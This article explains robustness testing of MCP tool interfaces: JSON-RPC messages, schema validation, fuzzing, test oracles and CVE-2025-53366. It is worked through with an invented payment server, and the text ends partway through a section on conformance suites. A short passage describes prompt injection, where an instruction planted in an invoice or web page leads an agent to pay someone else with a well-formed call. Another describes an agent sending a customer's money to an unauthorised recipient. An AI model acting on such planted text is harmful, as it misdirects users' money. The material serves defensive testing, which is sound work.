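# Robustness testing of AI agent tool interfaces: malformed calls, out-of-sequence calls and the limits of syntactic tests

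## How a tool call travels and the ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text. To look up a flight or send money, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Other programs run the tool and return the result, which the model reads before it continues. The agent's tool interface consists of the available tools, the message format and the rules for exchanging messages.

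Robustness is correct behaviour under invalid input or stress. Robustness testing of a tool interface means deliberately sending bad messages across it and observing what the software does. The software should seldom carry out a bad call. A payment server that receives an amount of minus 40 behaves correctly if it refuses, returns a usable reason, stores nothing and stays available to the next caller. It fails if it crashes, which is the easiest kind of failure to see, or if it stays up and books the payment. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures visible at a server's interface into omissions, incorrect content and timing violations, and points out that a server can keep running while it delivers incorrect service.

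### The interfaces in use

Most published tests concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It grew out of function calling, in which the model produces a structured call and the application executes it. With function calling, developers have to connect each tool to each application separately, using the model vendor's format. MCP gives applications and tools a common protocol, so any application with an MCP client can use any MCP server.

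Developers can also create tools from the OpenAPI descriptions that many web services already have. These list a service's operations and their parameters in a machine-readable format. Agent-to-agent protocols, such as Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, pass tasks between agents. The same kinds of test apply to all these interfaces, but the checks happen in different places. Under plain function calling, for instance, there may be no separate server to reject a bad argument, so the application that executes the call has to do it.

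MCP is in heavy use. Its maintainers, writing as Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month in July 2026 across the four main SDKs, the shared libraries developers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a lower figure of over 400 million and reports more than 950 servers in Anthropic's own directory. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. All these numbers come from organisations with a stake in the protocol. The download counts also include repeat downloads by automated builds, and the foundation gives a ratio without the number of calls behind it. These figures are better evidence of fast growth than of how many people depend on MCP.

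The SDK figures also matter for testing because a check missing from an SDK can be missing from every client and server built on it, unless the developer adds the check independently. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress this in *MCPGuard*, which presents a method for finding where SDKs depart from the specification.

The maintainers publish the specification in dated revisions, two of which matter here. In the 2025-11-25 revision, client and server open a session before they exchange calls. The 2026-07-28 revision is stateless, so the server handles each request independently.

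### From model output to tool code and back

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier 50 euros. The client has already asked the server which tools it offers, and the agent framework, the software between the model and the tools, has placed their names, descriptions and schemas in the text that the model reads. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values that a message may contain. The call then takes this route:

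1. The model writes output that names a tool and gives its arguments, usually in JSON, a text format for structured data.
2. The agent framework separates the call from any prose around it, parses it, and picks the client that is connected to the right server. MCP's own term for the application that contains the framework and the clients is the host.
3. The client wraps the tool's name and arguments in a protocol message, normally by way of an SDK.
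4. The transport carries the message. For a server on the same machine this is the process's standard input and output; for a remote server it is HTTP.
5. The server's SDK decodes the message, turns it into a typed object, applies any session checks and hands it to the tool's code.
6. The tool's code does the work, often by calling a further service such as a bank.
7. The result returns along the same route, and the framework adds it to the text that the model reads next.

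At each step one program reads what another wrote, and either program may have a fault. The faults a test can find therefore depend on where the tester inserts the bad message. Sending bytes straight to the server's transport tests steps 5 and 6 but not the framework. Inserting a damaged result at step 7 tests the client, the framework and the model, but not the server.

### The messages

MCP writes its messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a small general-purpose format for calling procedures in another program, which the JSON-RPC Working Group (2010) specified long before agents of this kind existed. A request that creates the payment looks like this in the 2025-11-25 revision:

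```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_payment",
    "arguments": { "recipient": "acct_204718", "amount": 50 }
  }
}
```

The `method` is `tools/call` whichever tool the agent wants; the tool's name sits one level down, in `params`. The `id` lets the sender match the reply to the request when several are open at once:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
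  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "payment_id: pay_7Q2M" }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

A small change to these fields can change the type of message. In JSON-RPC, a request without an `id` is a notification, and the server must not reply to it. If a bug drops the `id` from a payment call, the sender gets no reply, even if there is an error. JSON-RPC discourages an `id` of `null` but allows it, while the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2025) forbids it. A general JSON-RPC library can therefore accept a message that MCP does not allow.

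A reply contains either a `result` or an `error`, never both. An `error` reports that something was wrong with the request or that the server broke down while handling it:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "error": { "code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: create_paymnt" }
}
```

JSON-RPC reserves several error codes: -32700 for text that is not valid JSON, -32600 for JSON that is not a valid request, -32601 for a method that does not exist, -32602 for invalid parameters and -32603 for an internal error. The call with the misspelt tool name above gets -32602, not -32601, because its method, `tools/call`, exists.

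MCP adds a separate channel for failures that the tool itself reports. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) the maintainers reserve protocol errors for such things as unknown tools and malformed requests. Failures of an outside service, unacceptable argument values and breaches of business rules go into an ordinary `result` with the flag `isError` set to true:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
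  "id": 4,
  "result": {
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Declined: insufficient funds." }],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The protocol separates tool errors from protocol errors because a model can often act on a tool error. It can read that a date lies in the past and try a later one, but it can do little about a broken message envelope that the client produced. Clients should therefore pass tool errors on to the model, and may pass on protocol errors. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the TypeScript SDK, is more categorical and describes a protocol error as one that the model never sees. That SDK also converts nearly every exception that a tool's code throws into an `isError` result, so a bug in the tool can reach the model as though it were advice about the arguments.

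A tool call sent over HTTP also returns an HTTP status code, which is easy to misread. Apollo GraphQL's *Error handling*, written by the developers of one commercial server, explains that this code reflects the transport and not the outcome of the tool call. A declined payment can arrive with an HTTP success code, inside a JSON-RPC `result`, with only the flag and a sentence of text to show that it was declined. A monitoring script that counts HTTP errors would count it as a success.

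### A payment server

An invented payment server will serve as the running example. It offers two tools. `create_payment(recipient, amount)` records a payment and returns a `payment_id`; `confirm_payment(payment_id)` sends the money. The `payment_id` is a handle, an identifier that a server issues in one call and expects back in a later one. For the first tool the server publishes this definition:

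```json
{
  "name": "create_payment",
  "description": "Record a payment in euros. Sends nothing until confirmed.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "recipient": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^acct_[0-9]{6}$" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 500 }
    },
    "required": ["recipient", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
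  }
}
```

`inputSchema` is written in JSON Schema. A call must contain both fields and no others. The amount must be a number from 0.01 to 500, inclusive, and the recipient must be `acct_` followed by six digits.

Each keyword does less than a newcomer might expect. `minimum` constrains only numbers, so without `"type": "number"` the string `"-40"` would pass. `pattern` looks for a match anywhere in the string, so it needs `^` and `$` to anchor it to the start and end. JSON Schema also allows unknown fields by default. If the last line were missing, a model might add `"currency": "USD"` as if the tool offered a choice of currency, and the server could ignore the field and record 50 euros.

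Publishing a schema also doesn't enforce it. MCP's rules require servers to validate all tool inputs, but the code to do so may be missing. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap in the handling of MCP's own messages. The protocol's schema limits a field called `costPriority` to values between 0 and 1, but the official Python SDK accepted 1001.

### Four levels of validity

A tool call can go wrong at four levels. Its text must parse, it must fit the schema, the server must permit it at that point, and it must do what the user and the tool's owner authorised. A call that fails at one level usually doesn't reach the next.

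Parsing fails when the text is not JSON at all, for instance because the connection broke halfway through the number 50:

```text
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":
"create_payment","arguments":{"recipient":"acct_204718","amount":5
```

The server's JSON parser can detect a truncated message, but it may be unable to tell the client which call it is rejecting, because the `id` was in the text it could not read. JSON-RPC prescribes a `null` `id` in that case. If the model's output itself is cut off, the agent framework's parser encounters the error first. An obvious repair is to append the missing brackets, but this can produce a valid call to pay 5 euros even if the amount was cut off after its first digit.

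A call can parse and still break the schema:

```json
{ "recipient": "acct_204718", "amount": 5000 }
```

Any component that holds a tool's schema can catch a call that violates it. The server sends the schema to every client that requests its list of tools, so the framework or the client could stop the call before it leaves the user's machine. The server must still check, because it cannot verify that the client did. The tool's schema governs the arguments, while MCP's own schema governs the message around them, so a `tools/call` request with no `name` violates MCP's schema whatever the tool. A malformed call is one that cannot be parsed or that breaks either schema.

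Order is a different matter. Here the agent calls `confirm_payment` before it has created any payment:

```json
{ "payment_id": "pay_7Q2M" }
```

The argument is a string, as the tool requires, and the message is well formed. The call is out of sequence because the server has issued no such handle. The same call would be correct after `create_payment` had returned that value, and wrong again once the payment had gone through. Only the server can reliably tell these cases apart, because only it holds the record of payments. A client that logs the handles it has received could catch some out-of-sequence calls, but it would not learn that a payment had expired. The protocol has its own ordering rules in addition to the tool's, and Sun and colleagues describe a message that breaks them as "structurally valid yet illegal in its session context".

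Authorisation fails in a call like this one, when the user asked for 50 euros to go to `acct_204718`:

```json
{ "recipient": "acct_991350", "amount": 50 }
```

Semantic misuse is a well-formed call, made in order, that does something the user or the tool's owner did not authorise. For example, an agent may send a customer's money to a stranger even though the account exists, the amount is in range, and the agent confirms the payment with the handle the server has just returned. The server's access controls do not help much, because they establish whether the customer may make payments, not whether she wanted this one. The server could reject the payment if it kept a list of approved recipients. Otherwise, the agent framework, which has the conversation, could compare the call with the request, or the user could notice. The protocol's maintainers therefore advise clients to show tool inputs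 to the user before calling the server and to ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. Both are recommendations, so a client can follow the protocol without doing either.

The four levels differ in what a checker must know. Parsing needs only the text, and a schema check needs the text and the schema. Judging order requires the server's records, and judging authorisation requires knowing what somebody wanted, which the call does not contain. Software engineers have studied the first three levels for years as API misuse, which Owotogbe and colleagues summarise as incorrect call order, invalid parameters and data format violations. That list omits authorisation, probably because a conventional program makes the calls its programmer wrote, while an agent composes new calls from whatever it has read.

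### Where bad calls come from

An amount of 5000 may come from a mistake by the model, a bug in the client or an attack. The server receives the same bytes in each case, so a tester can check its response without reproducing the cause. The causes still matter because they determine which bad calls are likely.

Models make mistakes in arguments, such as inventing identifiers, sending a number as a string, or asking for a date that has passed. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* uses the last mistake as its example, with a model trying to book a flight that departs before today.

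Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, trace faults in MCP-based systems to the SDKs, the models and the server's own code. They distinguish a fault, an incorrect piece of software, from the failure that may follow when someone uses it. A server can have a fault for months without failing if no client sends the call that triggers it, so testers send unusual calls to trigger such faults early.

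An exchange can go wrong even when both programs follow the protocol correctly, if they follow different revisions. The March 2025 text, in Model Context Protocol (2025), listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool errors, though the two are often the same mistake. In November the maintainers assigned all input validation failures to the tool's channel so that the model could correct itself. A client that expects the older behaviour may then treat a refused payment as completed, because it checks for an `error` and receives a `result`. The stateless revision breaks compatibility more sharply. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires each request to carry a `_meta` field with details such as the protocol version. The payment request printed above is complete under the 2025-11-25 revision, but it has no `_meta` field, so a server that accepts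 only the 2026-07-28 revision must reject it.

Networks truncate, delay and lose messages. Losing a reply can be worse than losing a request. If the reply to `confirm_payment` is lost, the client cannot tell whether the money was sent, and retrying might send it twice.

Attackers can send any bytes they like to a server they can reach, without using an agent. Agents also exchange messages with third-party servers that the user's application does not control, and a hostile server can return results that no legitimate server would. An attacker who can neither reach the server nor control one may still put instructions, such as to pay someone else, in an invoice or web page that the model reads. This is prompt injection, and the resulting call can be correct in syntax, schema and timing.

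## Generating malformed calls

Fuzzing is automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs, many of them invalid. It lets a tester try thousands of malformed calls rather than the few they could write by hand. According to *A Survey of Protocol Fuzzing* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the technique became prominent through a 1990 study in which Miller and colleagues fed random characters to Unix command-line programs. Fuzzers have since become more elaborate, but most still have the same three basic parts: a generator that produces an input, an executor that runs the program on it, and a bug collector that checks whether anything went wrong.

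The choice of generator matters for tool calls because if the server rejects every input at the first check, the tests show only that this check works.

### Random bytes and altered recordings

The simplest generator writes random bytes, which test little of a tool server beyond its JSON parser. Every MCP message must contain `"jsonrpc":"2.0"`, which is 15 characters long, and the chance that 15 random bytes match it is 1 in 256^15, or roughly 1 in 10^36. Optional spaces and flexible field order improve the odds only negligibly. The parser rejects the input, so the code that handles payments never runs. *Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book, therefore recommends starting from valid inputs and making small changes to them.

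Small changes to the bytes still waste many attempts. The digit 5 in `"amount": 50` occupies one byte, and a fuzzer can flip any of its eight bits. Three of the flips produce another digit, so the amount becomes 10, 40 or 70 euros, all of which are valid. The other five produce a byte that isn't allowed there, such as `=` or `%`, and the JSON no longer parses. None of the eight flips produces a call that parses but violates the schema.

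Structured mutation works better than changing bytes blindly. The fuzzer parses the recorded call, changes one part of the data and writes the call out again, so it can replace 50 with -40 or a list and leave the rest intact. *SeriCrypt* (2026), which presents a framework for building cryptographic protocol messages, gives some evidence for this advantage. On six protocols, structured mutation reached more of the servers' code in four hours than two established fuzzers did, and most blind byte changes failed the servers' cryptographic checks. A JSON parser rejects far fewer altered messages than a cryptographic check does, so the advantage is probably smaller for tool calls.

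Recordings contain only what clients have already sent, so they omit optional fields that nobody uses. They may also contain real account numbers, and replaying them against a live payment server could send real money, so testers need a separate copy of the server.

### Coverage guidance

A mutation fuzzer makes better use of its attempts if it records which parts of the server's code each input executes. This is coverage guidance, a method familiar from the popular fuzzer AFL. The loop runs as follows:

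1. Load a set of starting inputs, the corpus, such as a few recorded payment calls.
2. Pick an input from the corpus and mutate it.
3. Send the result to an instrumented copy of the server, one with extra code that records which branches run.
4. If the server crashes, hangs or fails another check, save the input for a developer.
5. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, add it to the corpus. Otherwise discard it.
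6. Reset the server and return to step 2, until the time runs out.

Step 5 lets the fuzzer build a complicated input gradually. Suppose the server has special code for payments above 100 euros to accounts whose number begins with 9. A call for 400 euros satisfies the first condition and reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it. It then only has to find a matching account number, rather than meet both conditions at once.

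Coverage guidance requires control over the server's code, or at least over how it runs, which rules out most remote servers run by others. It is also poor at detecting missing checks. If the payment server has no code to enforce the minimum amount, there is no branch for the fuzzer to discover, and a call for minus 40 euros produces the same coverage as a call for 50.

### Generation from a schema

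A generator can avoid much of this guesswork if it is given the format. A grammar describes how to write valid text, so a generator that follows the JSON grammar always produces valid JSON. A schema specifies the permitted fields, types and values. With both, the generator can build a valid call and then break one chosen rule.

Testers of web services were generating test inputs from interface descriptions before MCP existed. According to Sun and colleagues, QuickREST derives both its input generators and the properties it checks from OpenAPI descriptions, while Schemathesis derives fuzzers from OpenAPI or GraphQL, another format for describing web interfaces. Developers who have created agent tools from an OpenAPI description can run such a tester against the underlying web service, although this does not test the MCP server or its SDK. For an MCP tool, a fuzzer can work from the `inputSchema`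 in the server's list of tools, without further documentation.

*EVSEFuzz* (2026), which presents a tool for testing protocol implementations, describes a simple schema fuzzer. The fuzzer omits required fields, adds unsupported ones and repeats fields with different values. It gives each message one to seven fields, to match the usual length of a client's message, and fills them with random values.

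### Sixteen faulty payment calls

The schema of `create_payment` is small enough to work through completely. Each malformed call differs in one way from a valid call with recipient `acct_204718` and amount 50. JSON has six types (string, number, Boolean, null, array and object), and each field accepts only one, so each field has five wrong types.

| Fault | What the generator sends | Calls |
|---|---|---|
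| Omitted field | no `recipient`; no `amount` | 2 |
| Wrong type for `recipient` | `204718`, `true`, `null`, `["acct_204718"]`, `{"id": "acct_204718"}` | 5 |
| Wrong type for `amount` | `"50"`, `true`, `null`, `[50]`, `{"value": 50}` | 5 |
| Amount out of range | `0`, `500.01` | 2 |
| Broken pattern | `"acct_20471"`, one digit short | 1 |
| Extra field | `"currency": "USD"` | 1 |

That makes 16 calls, each with a single fault. If the server accepts one, the check for that fault is missing. A refusal is weaker evidence that the check exists, because the server might have refused for an unrelated reason, such as an expired login.

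Ten calls for types are useful because validation libraries differ in how they handle wrong types. Pydantic, which the Python SDK uses for its message types, converts the string `"50"` to a number by default. A server that relies on Pydantic alone may therefore accept the string and book the right amount, although the schema forbids it.

Testing one invalid value per rule is also a minimum. A recipient value can break the pattern with a missing digit, a capital letter or a line break after the last digit. A string with that line break can pass one validator and fail another, because `$` also matches just before a final line break in Python's standard regular-expression module but normally does not in JavaScript.

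*CornerCase* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests numeric limits with values just below, at and just above the boundary. For the upper limit on `amount`, these might be 499.99, 500 and 500.01, of which only the last is invalid. Testing 500 exposes a server that wrongly rejects the limit itself, perhaps because the programmer wrote "less than 500".

CornerCase takes its rules from a protocol's written specification, so it can also test rules that no schema contains. A language model extracts the rules section by section and then writes tests for each one. These tests revealed up to 22 times as many discrepancies between implementations as tests the model wrote in one go. Singha and colleagues reported 42 anomalies in software for five internet protocols, and developers had acknowledged 26 of them as bugs and fixed 18. The study did not cover MCP, but MCP also has rules that appear only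 in prose.

### Combined faults and pairwise selection

A call can have several faults at once. In the payment tool, `recipient` has eight states: valid, omitted, five wrong types and a string that doesn't match the pattern. `amount` has nine, and the extra field is either present or absent. This gives 8 × 9 × 2 = 144 combinations. One of these is valid, 16 have a single fault, 71 have two and 56 have three.

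A program can send 144 calls quickly, but each additional field multiplies the total. A tool with nine fields of eight states each has 8^9, or 134,217,728, combinations.

Pairwise selection reduces the number of calls by requiring only that, for any two fields, every pair of their states occur together in at least one call. Nine fields form 36 pairs of fields, each with 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of states, which makes 2,304 pairs to cover. One call covers 36 of them, and a well-chosen set of 64 calls covers them all. For the payment tool the reduction is much smaller, from 144 calls to 72, because `recipient` and `amount` alone have 72 pairs of states. Pairwise selection relies on few faults needing three particular states at once, and it may miss those that do.

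Invalid values weaken pairwise selection, because many validators stop at the first error. A call with no recipient and an invalid amount of 5000 euros may produce an error about the recipient while the amount goes unchecked. Testers can avoid this by sending invalid values one at a time and using pairwise selection only for valid options. A few calls with two invalid values are still worth sending, since error-handling code has bugs too. A server might correctly reject the 5000 euros and then crash trying to log the missing recipient.

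### Properties and shrinking

In property-based testing, the tester states one rule that must hold for every input, rather than stating the expected answer for each input. For the payment server, one rule is that a call that breaks the schema gets an error and leaves no payment behind. A library generates calls until one violates the rule or the test reaches its limit.

The first failing call is often hard to read:

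```json
{ "recipient": ["kq", { "z": -3 }], "amount": null, "vv": 81.5 }
```

Suppose the server crashes on this call. The library then shrinks the call by removing or simplifying one part at a time, sending the result and keeping each change only if the server crashes again. The server still crashes after the library drops `vv` and then `recipient`. When the library drops `amount`, the server returns an ordinary error, so the library puts the field back. The remaining call is `{ "amount": null }`, from which a developer can quickly work out that the code compares the amount with 0.01 before checking that it is a number.

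Shrinking works only if the same call fails every time, so the tester has to reset the server between attempts. The shrunken call can also mislead a hurried developer. If the server enforces no lower limit, a failing call for −7316.42 euros may shrink to a call for 0 euros, and the developer may forbid only zero and still allow negative amounts.

### Faults outside the tool's schema

All 16 payment calls are correct JSON in a correct envelope. Other faults lie in the text itself or in the message around the arguments. Here the generator repeats a field:

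```json
{ "recipient": "acct_204718", "amount": 50, "amount": 400 }
```

A malformed call can contain the same key twice, for example an amount of 50 euros followed by an amount of 400. Many JSON parsers keep only the last value and discard the other before validation starts, and either amount would fit the schema. This is dangerous when two programs read the same text differently. A gateway that keeps the first amount approves 50 euros, and a server that keeps the last one books 400.

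Validation also comes too late if reading or parsing a message exhausts the available memory. A long run of opening brackets can overflow the call stack if the parser calls itself once for each level of nesting. A 200-megabyte recipient string fails the pattern check, but the server usually reads the whole string into memory before checking it. MCP's standard-input transport separates messages with line breaks, so if a client never sends one, a server without a size limit can keep storing data until it runs out of memory.

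Numbers cause errors that are harder to notice. JSON sets no limit on precision, but JavaScript normally stores a number as a 64-bit floating-point value, so the integer 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992. If a tool uses numbers to identify accounts, the changed number could identify someone else's account. Python's standard JSON parser accepts `NaN`, short for "not a number", although the JSON standard excludes it. Code that rejects only amounts below 0.01 or above 500 accepts `NaN`, because both comparisons are false.

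Invalid Unicode has caused problems in practice. MCP messages must be encoded in UTF-8, and the Python SDK's maintainers fixed the handling of invalid UTF-8 bytes on standard input in March 2026, according to the commit log in Morph's *The official Python SDK for Model Context Protocol servers and clients*. The escape sequence `\ud800`, which stands for half of a two-part character, is harder to detect because JSON's grammar permits it. It can raise an exception much later, when the server writes the string to a file.

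Singha and colleagues found a similar delayed failure in two web servers. They requested an address containing an encoded null byte, a character that many programs treat as the end of a string. The server h2o redirected the request to an equivalent address, which could start an endless loop. Caddy passed the byte to the file system and returned an internal error.

Request ids need separate tests. MCP forbids a client to reuse an id within a session. If a faulty client reuses one for two open `create_payment` requests, it cannot tell the replies apart and may confirm the wrong payment. If the `id` is missing, the tester has no reply to wait for and must check the server's records to see whether the payment was booked. Many of these messages require a client that writes raw text, since an ordinary client SDK may refuse to construct them.

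### CVE-2025-53366: a missing field in the Python SDK

Versions of the official Python SDK before 1.9.4 have a serious fault of this type, CVE-2025-53366. The advisory, as given in OSV's *GHSA-3qhf-m339-9g5v* (2025), explains that a malformed request could cause an unhandled exception, after which the service returned HTTP 500 errors until someone restarted it. The advisory credits Rich Harang with the report.

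Miggo's *CVE-2025-53366*, a security company's analysis of the fix, traces the fault to the loop that receives messages. The loop passed each request to a validation function that raised an exception if the request was invalid, and no code caught it. The corrected loop catches the exception and returns a JSON-RPC error. NVD's *CVE-2025-53366 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of the vulnerability, links to the maintainers' advisory and to the fix, pull request 822.

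The maintainers added a regression test, and a copy in Glama's *Claude Debug* shows how little a request had to lack. It sends `initialize`, the message that opens a session, without `params`:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "initialize" }
```

JSON-RPC allows a request to omit `params`, but MCP requires them for `initialize`. The test expects error -32602 with the matching `id` when `initialize` omits them. It then sends a `tools/call` without `params` to check that the session can still respond. A companion test sends ten bad requests in quick succession and expects ten errors.

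Random bytes would almost never produce this request, but a generator that omits each required field in turn would produce it early. The full record in GCVE (2025) lists the method of discovery as unknown, so the case cannot be counted as a success for fuzzing.

GitHub rated the vulnerability 8.7 out of 10. An attacker with network access needs no login and no action by a user, though the attack can only disrupt the service, not expose or alter data. Four days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the vulnerability's exploitation status as "none". According to the advisory, the impact depends on the deployment. If a desktop application starts the server for one user, the attack may break only a single session. On a shared payment server, the same request could stop payments for every customer.

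### Open-source fuzzers for MCP

Several of these methods are available in free tools. According to its developer's description on PyPI, *MCP Server Fuzzer*, mcp-fuzzer generates tool arguments and protocol messages from schemas. It uses Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing. It treats the server as a black box and does not measure coverage, so it can test both remote and local servers.

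Agent-Hellboy's documentation site, *MCP Server Fuzzer*, describes a realistic phase that uses valid data and an aggressive phase that uses malicious data. Some of the malicious data, such as a harmful file path, may fit the schema. By default, the fuzzer runs only the aggressive phase, with ten runs per tool. Ten runs cannot cover even the 16 single-fault payment calls. If each run picked one of the 16 at random, with equal chances, it would take about 54 runs on average to cover them all. The documentation's examples often set 50 or 100 runs.

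Fuzzing can do damage because each accepted call runs the tool. mcp-fuzzer can confine file operations to one directory and block system commands, though its developer warns users not to rely on this alone. These measures protect the machine running the fuzzer, but a remote payment server would still process any call it accepted.

mcplint, a tool written in Rust, is younger. Rust Digger's *mcplint* (2025) dates its first release to 12 December 2025 and version 0.4.0 to two days later. The documentation in Docs.rs' *mcplint 0.4.0* lists 56 validation rules, including ten for edge cases such as null bytes, deep nesting, overflow and timeouts. It also advertises coverage-guided fuzzing, with a default run of 300 seconds and four parallel workers. But the documentation does not explain how mcplint obtains coverage from a server that it starts as an ordinary process or reaches over a network.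 Without instrumentation the tool cannot carry out step 3 of the loop above, so the label needs some other justification.

Most of what is known about both tools comes from their developers, and others have largely not tested their claims. Sun and colleagues compared MCPGuard with two conformance suites, not with a fuzzer. On Docs.rs, mcplint's developer reports 3,068 tests, but these check mcplint's own code, not how many faults it finds in servers. A more informative trial would plant known faults in a server, such as an unchecked minimum or an uncaught exception, and count how many each fuzzer detects.

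## Deciding whether a reply is wrong

A fuzzer can send thousands of malformed payment requests in an hour, but the test still needs a rule, called an oracle, for judging the replies. A weak oracle needs little information but misses most faults, while a strong one finds more but requires the tester to establish the correct behaviour first.

The payment server should refuse the call to pay minus 40 euros. A tester can make five checks, from weakest to strongest: that the server keeps running after the call, that any error has the right code, that the reply fits its schema, that other implementations behave the same way, and that the behaviour follows the written rules.

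### Crashes and hangs

The weakest oracle requires no description of the tool. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, describe it as "doesn't crash, doesn't hang". Their system, Ballista, called 233 functions of POSIX, a standard interface that many operating systems share, with mixtures of valid and invalid arguments. The same check worked for every function because the operating system reports whether the test process ended abnormally and a timer catches hangs. On ten mature operating systems, between 42% and 63% of the functions had robustness problems.

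For a tool server, the tester can watch the process, set a time limit and follow each malformed call with a valid one from a second client. The valid call catches faults such as CVE-2025-53366, which left a server running but able to return only HTTP 500 errors. If the bank sometimes takes 40 seconds to process a legitimate payment, a five-second time limit will produce false reports of hangs.

Ballista graded failures on a scale that Koopman, Sung and colleagues, in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, had defined in 1997. The initials of its five classes spell CRASH. Applied to the call for minus 40 euros, they look like this:

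| Class | Meaning | What the payment server does |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The failure spreads beyond one task | Stops working for every customer |
| Restart | A task hangs until someone kills it | Never answers, and the session stays blocked |
| Abort | A task ends abnormally | Crashes this customer's session only |
| Silent | No error appears although one is due | Books the payment and returns a `payment_id` |
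| Hindering | The error is the wrong one | Refuses, but blames an unknown recipient |

### Silent acceptance

Ballista detects catastrophic, restart and abort failures, but not silent or hindering ones. Kropp and colleagues saw no way to detect these without detailed information about each function. A silent failure looks the same as a success. For example, the reply to the call for minus 40 euros has the same fields as the reply to a call for 50, so only someone who knows that the amount is invalid can tell that something went wrong.

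Koopman and colleagues looked for silent failures in their earlier study of five operating systems. They ran 2,059 combinations of arguments through a few common file operations and searched the log for successes that should have been errors. To do this, they had to decide which successes were wrong. A program that reads one byte past the end of its buffer has made a mistake, but the hardware usually protects memory in larger blocks and cannot detect it. Koopman and colleagues thought it unreasonable to treat this as a failure of the operating system, so they counted only accesses to two addresses, 0 and −1. The payment server has a similar limit, because it cannot detect a mistyped account number from the call if that number belongs to somebody else.

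The choice of oracle can also change which product looks best. FTX, which ran on high-availability computers, was the only one of the five systems with no restart failures, while QNX had many aborts. Yet Koopman and colleagues note that QNX did better than FTX if silent failures are the main concern. They regard the letters in CRASH as being in order of severity for an ordinary workstation, but not for every system. A payment server is an exception because silently accepting an invalid call can put a false payment in the accounts, whereas a crash delays a payment.

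Testers of MCP tools have an advantage over testers using Ballista because each tool publishes an `inputSchema`. A call generated to break one of the schema's rules is known to be invalid, so if the server reports success, the test has found a silent failure without anyone having to describe the tool by hand. This method covers only the rules in the schema. Checking a rule such as "never pay the same invoice twice" requires an oracle specific to the tool.

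### Error codes and reply schemas

To find hindering failures, the tester must predict both the error code and the channel. If a misspelt tool name produces -32601 instead of -32602, a developer may look for the fault in the wrong part of the message. If a server that follows the 2025-11-25 revision rejects an amount of minus 40 euros with a protocol error instead of a tool error, the model may not receive the reason. A test that accepts any error would pass both replies.

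An error oracle can be too strict. If a call has no recipient and a negative amount, the server may reasonably report either error. Koopman and colleagues allow for this by counting a hindering failure only when the error code is outside the set of reasonable codes. The same tolerance makes sense for the wording of error messages, which developers change often.

The next oracle checks the form of a successful reply. An MCP tool may publish an `outputSchema`, the counterpart of its `inputSchema`, and the server must then return structured results that fit it. Suppose the schema for `create_payment` requires a `payment_id` that is a string beginning with `pay_`, and the server returns this:

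```json
{ "payment_id": null }
```

A server might return a reply that breaks its output schema if its database failed and the code reported success anyway. Any general schema validator will catch this mistake without payment-specific rules, and the check takes very little compute to run on every reply. But if the server books minus 40 euros and returns `pay_7Q2M`, the reply fits the schema, because an output schema describes the reply and not the call that led to it.

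### Disagreement between implementations

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several implementations and examines where their responses differ. If three payment servers refuse a payment of minus 40 euros and a fourth books it, the fourth is worth investigating, even if the tester has never read the rules.

CornerCase, the tool that extracts limits from protocol specifications, relies on this oracle. Singha and colleagues ran its tests on 38 implementations of five internet protocols. One test concerned BGP, which routers use to exchange paths to different networks. A router must reject a path that already contains its own group of networks, because traffic could otherwise travel in a loop. CornerCase sent a message with such a path. Two implementations, FRR and Batfish, rejected it, while GoBGP installed the route. The message was well-formed and nothing crashed,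 so the weaker oracles would have missed the bug. GoBGP's developers acknowledged and fixed it.

A disagreement between implementations does not show which one is wrong, or whether any of them is. Singha and colleagues found hundreds of discrepancies per protocol. Some were bugs, some were mistakes in the test set-up, and some were cases in which the specification arguably allows several behaviours. Sorting the discrepancies became slower than writing the tests and was the slowest part of the work, even though the researchers used a language model to group and rank them. MCP would produce many harmless disagreements. For example, servers that follow different revisions may report the same refused payment through different channels, and both may be right.

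Agreement between implementations proves little if they share a fault. Two servers built on one SDK inherit the same missing checks, so a useful comparison needs different SDKs. The method also requires at least two programs that are meant to do the same thing, so it suits the shared protocol code better than the payment tool, which may be the only one of its kind.

### Written rules and conformance suites

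The specification is the strongest oracle because it can show that an implementation is wrong even when every other implementation behaves the same way. MCP's specification marks its rules with keywords that many internet standards use: MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that an implementer may ignore for good reason, and MAY for an option. Conformance tests check whether an implementation follows these rules.

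MCP's maintainers use an official conformance suite to run clients and servers through set scenarios, record the messages and check the visible behaviour. The company Yaw Labs publishes another suite, which covers the transport, how sessions open and close, error handling and some schema checks. It adapts its tests to the features a server offers.

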